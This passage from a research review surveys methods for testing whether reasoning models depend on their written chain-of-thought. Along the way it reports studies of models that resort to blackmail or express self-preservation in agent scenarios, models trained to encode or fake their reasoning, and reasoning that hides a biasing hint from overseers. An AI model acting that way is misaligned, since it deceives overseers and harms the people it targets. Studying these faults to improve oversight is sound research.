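Those results come from a model that wrote about four sentences when prompted. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", partly by reinforcement learning, to write reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens. Early answering on these models mostly shows that the answer settles before the reasoning ends. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports almost no loss of accuracy when a model keeps the first three-quarters of its reasoning. With only the first quarter, the model still solves nearly half of the problems it originally got right. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) also finds that answers often stop changing well before the end. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by only 8.6%.

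So the later text often made no difference to the answer. This doesn't show that the early text did, because a model that can answer with no reasoning will probably also answer from the first quarter of it. *Broken Chains* (2026) compares truncated reasoning with no reasoning on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A Gemini model solved 67% of them with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. With a tenth of the usual tokens, a Grok model still solved 83%, while models from OpenAI and DeepSeek solved none. Unfinished reasoning can apparently mislead a model, so a wrong answer after a cut doesn't prove that the model needed the missing steps.

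A test that cuts reasoning short must also keep the model from resuming it. According to *OS-Pruner* (2026), several models continue reasoning in the answer section when their reasoning is cut very early. Their accuracy then reflects reasoning that the experimenter meant to exclude. Appending an opened answer box prevents this by starting the answer for the model.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. They stopped each text at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven kinds of edit and sampled eight continuations. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. A model passed on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the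 correct answer. Most models passed nearly every time, with more failures among small models and after early edits.

The models often recovered in writing, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning. A model that redoes a spoiled step in writing may depend heavily on its text, but a score that counts only changed answers would treat nearly all of the recoveries as evidence that the model didn't use its reasoning.

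Paraphrasing gave a different result from the one in 2023, shortening the reasoning and lowering accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues found that the reworded texts contained fewer expressions of doubt, which help models catch errors. A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing can therefore come from losing these expressions, even if the original wording hid no information.

### Testing one step at a time

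A test that looks only for a changed answer misses smaller effects. If a spoiled step lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 60%, the model will usually still give it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this loss of confidence. They take a correct text, corrupt one step, delete everything after it and look at the model's logits, which are its raw scores for each possible next token. The margin is

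$$LD = \frac{\ell_{\text{correct}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}}{S},$$

where $\ell_{\text{correct}}$ is the highest logit of any token that begins the correct answer, $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any other token, and $S$ is the typical spread of that model's logits. Dividing by $S$ makes models with different scales comparable. The effect of the corrupted step is the share of the margin it removes:

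$$NLDD = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the value is 75. A value near zero means the corruption hardly affected the model's confidence, and a value above 100 means a wrong token has overtaken the correct one.

Ye and colleagues call the step with the highest average value the "reasoning horizon". They report that it lies 70 to 85% of the way through the text, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their table of results is less uniform. It covers grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), matching of nested brackets (Dyck-n) and deductions about made-up categories (PrOntoQA).

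| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Dyck-n | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks fall between 70 and 85%. For two models on PrOntoQA, the peak is the last step, so no later text could be idle. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting the rest of the text cannot separate two explanations for a low value. A low value at step 5 may mean that the model doesn't use step 5, or that steps 1 to 4 already contained enough information.

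Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly but had an average value of −52.5, meaning that corrupting its reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer. The negative value shows that the original reasoning affected the model and lowered its confidence in the right answer, since a model that ignored its reasoning would score close to zero. Ye and colleagues instead take this as a sign that the model wrote its reasoning to fit an answer it already had.

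Resampling replaces a step with something else that the model itself might have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect text for each. For every sentence $S_i$, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second case the model writes a new sentence, $T_i$, in its place. They keep only the runs where $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$ and compare the answers:

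$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the answer with the original sentence and $A'$ is the answer without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was at first heading toward 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. In its thirteenth sentence it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Early answering misses it because the model, if stopped there, hadn't yet done the conversion it needed to answer correctly. Across all 20 texts, early answering gave most weight to sentences that carry out calculations, while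 resampling gave most weight to those that set a plan or express doubt.

Resampling measures whether the answer would have been different had the model written something else in place of a sentence, so a sentence can score low even if the model used it. If a model adding 17, 25 and 38 writes "25 + 38 = 63" instead of "17 + 25 = 42", it still arrives at 80. The score is then zero, even if in each case the model added the remaining number to the sum it had written.

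A model can also restate a removed sentence a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the sentence's content stays out of the text, and only then measure the effect on the outcome. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where models acting as agents sometimes resort to blackmail. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important after a single removal, but sentences that set out a plan stood out as more important after repeated removal. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcome very little, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Writing those statements evidently didn't lead to the blackmail, though a tendency towards self-preservation in the model's weights could still have contributed without appearing in the text.

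### Changing the model instead of the text

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, published in September 2026, compare the model's internal activity in two runs on the same question. In one run it answers directly, and in the other it answers after its written reasoning. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, breaks the activity at the answer position into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Wang and colleagues treat these features as concepts. They find the ones active in both runs, subtract them from the direct run and record how far the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ falls:

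$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \text{all features}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \text{shared features removed}).$$

The tests covered five open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer almost as much as removing an equal number of the most active features. Removing an equal number of unshared features had almost no effect. The drop varied with the layer and was usually largest past the middle of the network. How closely the two runs' features matched poorly predicted the size of the drop.

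A large $\Delta p$ means that the direct answer relies on concepts that are also active after reasoning, but it doesn't mean that the model used what it wrote. A model that ignored its reasoning would work out the answer from the question in both runs, so it could share most of its features between them and get a high score. Wang and colleagues found similar effects when they removed the features from the run with reasoning, but this doesn't settle whether those features came from the written reasoning or from the question.

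Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the weights. They object to tests that edit the text because a model can restore a deleted fact from memory. Their method takes one sentence of the reasoning and trains the model to find it less probable, updating only the part of each layer that seems to store facts. The altered model then answers the question with no written reasoning. If the answer changes after the removal of any one sentence, they count the whole text as faithful. A finer score for each sentence $r_i$ is the probability lost by the original answer $y$,

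$$p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*}),$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M^{(i)*}$ is the model after unlearning that sentence.

Unlearning can damage a model more widely, so Tutek and colleagues check for side effects. Answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same at least 94.8% of the time on average, and accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points. They also compared unlearning with Lanham and colleagues' test, which inserts mistakes into the reasoning, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations. For Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, it changed the answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 16.2% for inserted mistakes. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, inserted mistakes changed the answer more often, 49.7% of the time compared with 22.2% for unlearning.

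The answer may stay the same because the unlearning failed, because the model can reach it another way, or because the reasoning is inaccurate. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a lower bound. They also use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the test, with the same restriction, to answers that followed a hint the reasoning didn't mention.

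This test can't show that an answer depended on the written text either, because the altered model answers without writing anything. Suppose a model knows that whales are mammals, answers a question from that knowledge, and mentions the fact in its reasoning only as an explanation. Unlearning the fact would change the answer, so the reasoning would count as faithful. That is reasonable if the aim is to check whether the reasoning accurately reports what the model relied on. Testing whether the model used the sentence it wrote still requires changing that sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

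### Swapping the question and the reasoning separately

Causal mediation analysis measures how a question affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. Tests that edit only the reasoning don't measure the direct effect. The analysis takes two versions of a question, each with its own reasoning, and pairs the question from one with the reasoning from the other. Here the second version changes 25 to 35.

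| Question | Written reasoning | Answer if the model uses the written sum | Answer if it ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 + 38 | 17 + 25 = 42 | 80 | 80 |
| 17 + 25 + 38 | 17 + 35 = 52 | 90 | 80 |
| 17 + 35 + 38 | 17 + 25 = 42 | 80 | 90 |
| 17 + 35 + 38 | 17 + 35 = 52 | 90 | 90 |

Let $f(x, z)$ be the probability that the model answers 90, given question $x$ and reasoning $z$, and let $x'$ and $z'$ be the second version of each. Then

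$$\text{indirect effect} = f(x, z') - f(x, z), \qquad \text{direct effect} = f(x', z) - f(x, z).$$

The indirect effect is the change in the answer when someone replaces the reasoning and keeps the question. The direct effect is the change when they replace the question and keep the reasoning. If a model bases its answer only on the written reasoning, the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0. If it ignores the reasoning, these values are reversed.

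Real models usually fall in between. In a made-up example, the probability of 90 is 0.05 with the original question and reasoning, 0.65 after swapping only the reasoning, 0.25 after swapping only the question, and 0.95 after swapping both. The indirect effect is 0.60 and the direct effect is 0.20. Their sum, 0.80, is less than the total change of 0.90 because some of the change appears only when the question and reasoning agree.

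When GPT-3.5 did the long additions described earlier, a wrong suggestion in the instructions did far more harm than random numbers in the working, so the direct effect was large and the indirect effect was small. Ye and colleagues report that FRODO, a 2024 method by Paul and colleagues, also uses mediation analysis to estimate the indirect effects of reasoning steps.

A direct effect isn't always a fault. If we change 38 to 48 in the question, the line "17 + 25 = 42" remains correct, and a model that uses it still has to take the 48 from the question. A direct effect is a warning sign only when it bypasses a step that the written reasoning includes. Swapping can also produce reasoning that contradicts the question, as in the middle rows of the table. If the conflict leads the model to rely on the question instead, the indirect effect will look smaller than it is in ordinary use.

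Adding a hint to a question allows a cleaner swap, because reasoning that never mentions the hint fits the question with or without it. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a professor's wrong suggestion attached. They picked 40 questions where this hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one reasoning text that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that text, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

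The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues moved to a question that no longer mentioned the professor, the more often the model gave his answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. So the hint influenced the answer partly through the written reasoning, in choices such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. An overseer would have read reasoning that did affect the answer, but seen no sign that the hint had biased it. Because the researchers selected questions where the hint worked, the result shows how such influence reaches the answer, but not how common it is.

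### When the last line states the answer

Suppose a model writes "17 + 25 = 42. 42 + 38 = 80. So the answer is 80." If someone changes the final 80 to 90 and the model answers 90, its answer depends on the text. But the model could have worked out 80 from the question, written the two sums without using them, and then copied its answer from the last line. It would still pass this test, so the test can't show whether the model used the earlier steps.

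Replacing the whole reasoning text doesn't show whether the earlier steps did any work, because the replacement has its own last line, which may state the answer. Lanham and colleagues faced this problem when designing their paraphrase test. Their model almost always stated its answer in the final steps, so a paraphrase of the full text would trivially have led it to the same answer. They therefore reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest.

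Some results that seem to show that a model depends on its reasoning may show only that it depends on the ending. When the model was forced to answer AQuA questions early, its answers rarely matched its final ones until the last two sentences of reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues took as a sign that the reasoning mattered. The last sentences certainly did, but this result can't show whether the model used the earlier ones to write them. The same doubt applies to the two models in Ye and colleagues' table for which the last of 16 steps had the largest effect.

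A better test is to change an early step and check whether the next step changes to match. If someone changes the result of the first sum from 42 to 52 and the model then writes "52 + 38 = 90", it used the first sum to produce the second. Testing whether the answer depends on the second sum takes another edit.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) tested a series of such links. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, add two three-digit numbers, using 256 texts with the same layout. For 111 + 435, the text adds 400, then 30, then 5, states the sum and repeats it before the answer. At each step, the researchers changed a digit in one of the numbers the step needed and checked whether the model's next number changed to match. It did 39.3% of the time on average.

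The model didn't even copy reliably. When Kang and colleagues changed the result of the last addition, the model gave the changed number as the sum only about half the time and otherwise gave the original. They conclude that in at least half of the cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the text. That may be too strong, because the numbers to be added were still beside the altered result and the model could have added them again.

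They then let the model continue freely after an edit and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3% the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3.3% it followed the error to a wrong answer. In another 10% it added a step that compensated for the error and led back to the right answer. In the remaining 13.3% it reasoned from the error but still gave the right answer. The last two groups suggest that the model was writing towards an answer it already had. The corrections are harder to interpret, because a model could find the error either by checking the sum or by detecting that the text no longer led to the answer it already had.

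Longer reasoning has no fixed layout, so nobody can say in advance which steps should depend on which. Bogdan and colleagues look for these links in their resampled texts by comparing how often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is present with how often it appears when the earlier one is replaced. This measures the earlier sentence's total effect, including any effect through the sentences in between. To isolate the direct effect, they stop the model from attending to one sentence and measure how the model's predictions change in each later sentence. The two measures agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.20 over the 20 texts and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

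In the problem about binary digits, blocking attention revealed several links between steps. The decision to recheck the first answer, 20, affected both the later sentence about its conflict with 19 and the explanation that leading zeros don't count. But a step can affect later steps without affecting the answer. When Zhu and colleagues' model multiplied by 1, altering a carry changed the next digit of the working but not the product.

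## How far can the tests themselves be trusted?

To check a test of written reasoning, researchers need cases where they already know how the model reached its answer. They don't know this for ordinary models, so they have to build such cases or rely on human judgement.

### The same answer for different reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes pairs of models that should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one copy of a model might learn that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only for the first copy. The main experiments put the false fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

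For any one copy, a working measure should score the faithful explanation $u$ above the unfaithful one $v$. With $F$ for the measure and $N$ for the number of pairs,

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,F(u_i) > F(v_i)\,]$$

is the share of pairs that the measure ranks correctly, and guessing gives about 0.5. The table covers four kinds of question. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP, in the last row, compares the words of the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

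| Measure | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Dots in place of reasoning | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
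| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5, the level of guessing, in all eight cases, and the difference was statistically significant in only five. Early answering did well on fact-checking with Qwen but worse than guessing with Gemma. The measures that Zaman and Srivastava tried on larger Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve with size.

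Some of the labels are doubtful. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On the analogies, the models did so less than half the time, so the 0.94 there means little.

They also tried versions of the tests that record only whether the answer changed. With these, the early-answering result on fact-checking fell from 0.75 to 0.03 for Qwen. Ties probably explain much of this drop. If neither cut changes the answer, both explanations get the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Even so, the drop is a good reason to record probabilities where a model provides them.

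These results are less damaging to tests of causal dependence than they look, because most of the explanations were generated for the experiment and inserted as if the model had written them. A copy told in its prompt that Rihanna is a lawyer may still read "Rihanna is a researcher" in its reasoning and answer "no" because of it. A test of use should give that explanation a high score, but the experiment counts a high score as an error. The experiment is therefore a warning against treating these scores as a check on whether the text gives the model's real reason, but it provides much less evidence about whether the scores detect use.

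### Models trained to have a fault

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained known faults into copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. The tasks were making a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15 to 18% of these problems without reasoning and more than 92% with it, so the tasks seem to need written steps. Each copy learned from 5,000 examples per task, and a control copy learned from correct, unaltered reasoning.

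| Fault | What the copy learned to do | Measure meant to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Write the usual reasoning although the prompt already gives the answer | Necessity: remove the reasoning |
| Encoded reasoning | Write numbers and key words in a fixed code | Paraphrasability: reword the reasoning |
| Internalised reasoning | Write about an unrelated task, then give the right answer | Substantivity: put in reasoning from an unrelated task |

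All three measures compare the probability $p$ of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability $q$ of the same answer after the change. Necessity and substantivity are both

$$\frac{\log p - \log q}{-(\log p + \log q)},$$

and paraphrasability is the same with the sign reversed. A value near zero means that the change made no difference.

As training went on, each measure distinguished the fault it was meant to detect from the control. On the island task, the paraphrase signal appeared early but had faded by the end. Liu and colleagues had trouble keeping the encoded and internalised copies accurate, so damage from training may explain some of the readings.

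The success of the necessity measure is weaker evidence than it seems. When Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning from the rationalising copy, they left "the correct answer is 80" in the prompt, so the model could copy the answer without needing its reasoning. They didn't test whether the measure would catch a model that had silently worked out 80 for itself, which would be harder.

The formula also makes necessity scores hard to compare. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of the answer from 99% to 90%, the score is 0.83, but if it lowers the probability from 50% to 5%, the score is 0.62. A model that hardly needs its reasoning can therefore score higher than one that depends on it heavily, because it was more confident in the answer to begin with.

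### Checking against human labels

Another option is to ask people which texts look unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used a collection called FaithCoT-Bench, in which annotators labelled about 1,300 reasoning texts from four models. For two of the models, the collection includes a step-removal score. If $a$ is the answer and $z$ is a text of $T$ steps, the score is

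$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|\,P(a \mid z) - P(a \mid z \text{ without step } i)\,\big|.$$

The test should score a faithful text higher than an unfaithful one, but for randomly chosen pairs with one of each, it did so only 35% of the time. By the same measure, a rule that calls a text unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong gets 70%, and a language model prompted to act as judge gets 77%.

The score was most clearly wrong on correct answers, where faithful texts averaged 0.23 and rationalisations averaged 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem on its own can restore a missing step, so removing one changes little. A model that wrote its text around a given answer may have no other way to reach that answer.

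Annotators can't see a model's computation either, and they probably knew which answers were correct. Angdembay and colleagues therefore built a second set without annotators. They took problems a model had got wrong, suggested the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. The step-removal score again ranked the texts backwards, with 39% of pairs in the right order for Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B. This confirmation isn't fully independent, because the comparison texts came from problems the model had already solved unaided, where a missing step should matter least.

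The score may well measure dependence correctly. A model that took the answer 90 from a professor could depend on its written working more than a model that can do the sum itself, and an annotator would still be right to call the first model's working unfaithful.

A measure that catches a fault that researchers induce deliberately may miss the same fault when it arises by itself. Angdembay and colleagues told seven open models to justify a given answer, much as Liu and colleagues did with their rationalising copy. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell these texts from genuine solutions. The probes worked in all seven models. But in the two models that also had human labels, the same probes did no better than chance at picking out the texts that annotators had called unfaithful. Probes trained on the unmentioned suggestions did transfer,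 but only for some combinations of model and task.

### Edits that the model would not have written

A planted sentence can fail to change the answer because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail or report their employer to outsiders. At influential points in the reasoning, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed an alternative. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from the same model's reasoning in another run. None of these changed the final behaviour much. They also had the model write candidate sentences at the same points and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail or whistleblowing stopped altogether.

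The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 11.4% of sentences the model wrote on the spot. But the two kinds changed the model's plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%). The model's own sentences may also fit the details of the situation better, so their content could explain some of the difference in outcome. Either way, an experimenter who tried only handwritten doubts would have underestimated how much the reasoning mattered.

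Unnatural text can also cause the opposite mistake, because unfinished reasoning can mislead a model. A model made to answer after "17 + 25 = 42" may say 42, even if it could have got 80 directly from the question, because text that stops at a result usually stops at the answer. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that this kind of sensitivity to cut-off text explains the conflicting results for early answering.

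One remedy is to let the model write the altered text. In *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a model continues its own reasoning from the same starting point but with a deliberate error, so the style stays the same. The model then judges which continuation follows better. This tests whether the steps cohere. Testing whether the model uses them would require feeding the altered continuation back in and checking how it affects the answer.

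### Mistakes that the model repairs

Models often repair a planted mistake, as described earlier, so counting changed answers can understate how much they used the text. How often they repair it should depend on the mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) sorts mistakes by how much evidence the text still contains for the right value. If the working has "17 + 35" where the question has 25, the model can look up the correct number. If the working has "17 + 25 = 52", the model has to redo the addition. If later lines also use 52, the text also contains evidence for the wrong value. Models should therefore recover most often from copying mistakes and least often from mistakes that later lines repeat. An experimenter could make the same model look more or less dependent on its reasoning by choosing where to put the mistake.

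The results also depend on the quality of the planted mistakes. Lanham and colleagues judged that theirs were plausible at least 80% of the time. The model may have had good reason to disregard the rest, which would make it appear to depend less on its written reasoning than it does.

It helps to run the test both with and without letting the model continue reasoning after the edit. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) plants an unhelpful thought, lets the model continue, and compares accuracy with and without the planted text. If the model must instead answer immediately after the same edit, it can't recover in writing. For example, the correct answer might be 80 and the edited line might point to 90. If the model answers 90 when forced but 80 when it may continue, it was using the line and then corrected it. If it answers 80 both times, the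 result is still ambiguous.

Silent repairs, where a model makes a mistake and later continues as though it hadn't, may be partly a product of the tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for them in unedited reasoning, which found them only on problems the model had probably seen during training. A model that silently ignores a planted error may therefore be reacting to something it would seldom write itself.

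### Facts that appear twice

Suppose the working reads "17 + 25 = 42. So the first two numbers make 42. 42 + 38 = 80." If we delete either of the first two sentences, the model can still get the 42 from the other. With invented numbers, the probability of 80 might be 0.95 with both sentences or either one alone, and 0.30 with neither. Each sentence then has a step-removal score of zero, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.65.

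Long reasoning is full of restatements, so testing one step at a time tends to undercount the steps a model uses. Macar and colleagues address this by resampling until an idea stays out of the text, which removes every sentence with the same content. But the model may still be able to work out the missing content from the question, and this is often the most important source. If the question asks for 17 plus 25, a model that can add them can always recover the 42, even when it has been removed from the reasoning.

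### Settling on an answer and then reading it

Repairs and repetition make reasoning look less used than it is, but a clean positive result can make it look more used than it is. Suppose a model is asked to add 17, 25 and 38, and a professor suggests 90. The model settles on 90, writes "17 + 25 = 52, 52 + 38 = 90" to get there, and then takes its final answer from the last number. If someone changes that number to 70, the model answers 70. If someone rewords the text, or changes the 38 in the question to 48 and leaves the text alone, the model still answers 90. By all three tests the model depends on its written reasoning, and in a sense it does, but the text only passed along an answer the model had already chosen.

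Changing an early step, as in the tests described earlier, could expose this. If the 52 is changed back to 42, a model that has already settled on 90 may write "42 + 48 = 90" to reach that answer.

It also helps to know whether the model could have had the answer before reasoning. Bürger and colleagues make the model answer without reasoning and keep only the cases where the probability of the answer is below 1%. In one task, Qwen3-8B chooses among ten thyroid conditions. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that passed this check, and a note that someone had queried the patient's thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a factor.

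They then took reasoning that the model had written without one of these details, cut it off where the answer had settled, and added the detail to the prompt. Adding sex moved the answer by only about 7% of that detail's total effect, and adding the thyroxine note moved it by about 14%. Most of the influence must have acted while the model was writing its reasoning. So a detail can affect the answer through reasoning that the model needs and still go unmentioned, even when the model isn't rationalising an answer it had already fixed.

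The 1% check rules out an answer that existed before the model began writing, but the model could still reach its answer halfway through and use the rest of the text to justify it.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for that moment in three open models, using maths, logic and science problems. They applied early answering after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, $p_i - p_{i-1}$. Every solution has a largest rise, but in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning on average, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The study excluded problems that a model could solve without reasoning, so the models formed these answers while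 writing.

To test whether the text on each side of the boundary mattered, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to harder competition problems by up to 5 each, then forced the model to answer.

| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged: edits up to the boundary, later text removed | Answer unchanged: edits after the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

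The middle column is good evidence that the model used the text in which its answer formed. Scalena and colleagues also conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence, which seems too strong, because 28% of the answers changed when half the later numbers were altered. The original working also remained intact before the altered text, so a model that detected a conflict could use the original version, as it could when facts appear twice.

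Cutting a text after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to recognise from a model's internal activity whether it had no answer, a temporary one or its final one. Trained only on maths problems, the probes detected the boundary in 69 to 99% of texts from the other sets, though they rarely picked the exact sentence. The model's internal activity evidently changes when its answer settles, and does so in similar ways across tasks.

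Other probing studies find the answer itself early. Scalena and colleagues report that Boppana and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the answer appeared in the text. Angdembay and colleagues report that Cox and colleagues (2026) could do so before the reasoning began, and that altering the activity had large effects. Those effects are more worrying than the early readings, because a probe alone shows only that the information is present. An early answer might be a first guess that the model goes on to test in writing. But if changing the early activity changes the final answer, the guess helps determine that answer.

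### What would show that a model works on the page

No single test can establish that training has taught a model to use its scratchpad, but the results below would together make a strong case because each rules out a different alternative explanation. The examples use the sum 17 + 25 + 38.

| Result | In the sum | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| An edit moves the answer to the value it implies | With 52 in place of 42, the model answers 90 | The edit only confused the model |
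| An early edit carries into later steps | The next line becomes "52 + 38 = 90" | The model reads only the last line |
| Accuracy falls when the model must answer at once | Without working, it often misses 80 | It had the answer before it started writing |
| A paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged | "Seventeen and twenty-five make forty-two" still leads to 80 | The answer depends on the exact wording or a hidden code |
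| A swapped question with the same text leaves the answer unchanged | The question now has 35 for 25, but the full working for 80 stays and the model answers 80 | The question reaches the answer by the direct path |
| The gain holds for kinds of edit absent from training | A model trained on altered digits also responds when a whole step is replaced | It learned to obey one kind of edit |
| The gain holds against a matched model | A copy with the same amount of ordinary training on the same sums follows edits less often | Extra practice produced the change |

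When a test edits the reasoning on a multiple-choice question, the value that the edit implies may not be among the options. Lanham and colleagues found that their model then often chose the nearest one. Open-ended questions avoid this problem. In tests that paraphrase the reasoning, the paraphrase has to preserve expressions of doubt, because losing them can lower accuracy even if the reasoning contains no hidden code.

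Swapping the question is a fair test only if the written reasoning contains everything needed for the answer. Even then, a model that passed perfectly would be less able to correct itself, because it would never look back at the question and so couldn't notice that it had copied a number wrongly.

A model trained intensively on one format may lose accuracy without reasoning simply because it has never had to answer that way, a possibility Liu and colleagues raise about their own measures. A matched model helps here too, provided that it learned the same format. If both models lose twenty points when they answer without reasoning, the loss can't be attributed to the new training method. Likewise, if both follow 60% of edits, the new method has produced no gain.

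## When does a task oblige a model to write its steps down?

A model that can get an answer straight from the question doesn't need written reasoning, even if it uses what it writes. Some tasks require the model to write its steps down, because they take more steps in a row than it can carry out before producing its next token.

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a question lists four swaps and asks for the final order.

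| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | E C B D A |

Each line depends on the one before. Within one run, results only move up through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the run can perform. But once the model has written "B A C D E", the next run has that order in its input and only has to make one more swap. A list of a thousand swaps then takes a thousand written lines, but no more layers than a list of four.

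Even without writing, the model's layers can handle more than one swap at a time. Together, the first two swaps move whichever cup is in position 2 to position 1, the one in position 3 to position 2, and the one in position 1 to position 3. The model can work this out while it combines the last two swaps, and then combine the two results. Four swaps therefore take two rounds, and 1,024 swaps take ten. The number of rounds grows far more slowly than the list of swaps, but it still grows, while a finished model has a fixed number of layers.

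Some long lists need no such chain. If the question lists turns of a dial, their order doesn't matter, so a layer can add them all up at once through attention, the operation by which it gathers information from earlier positions.

### What the theorems prove

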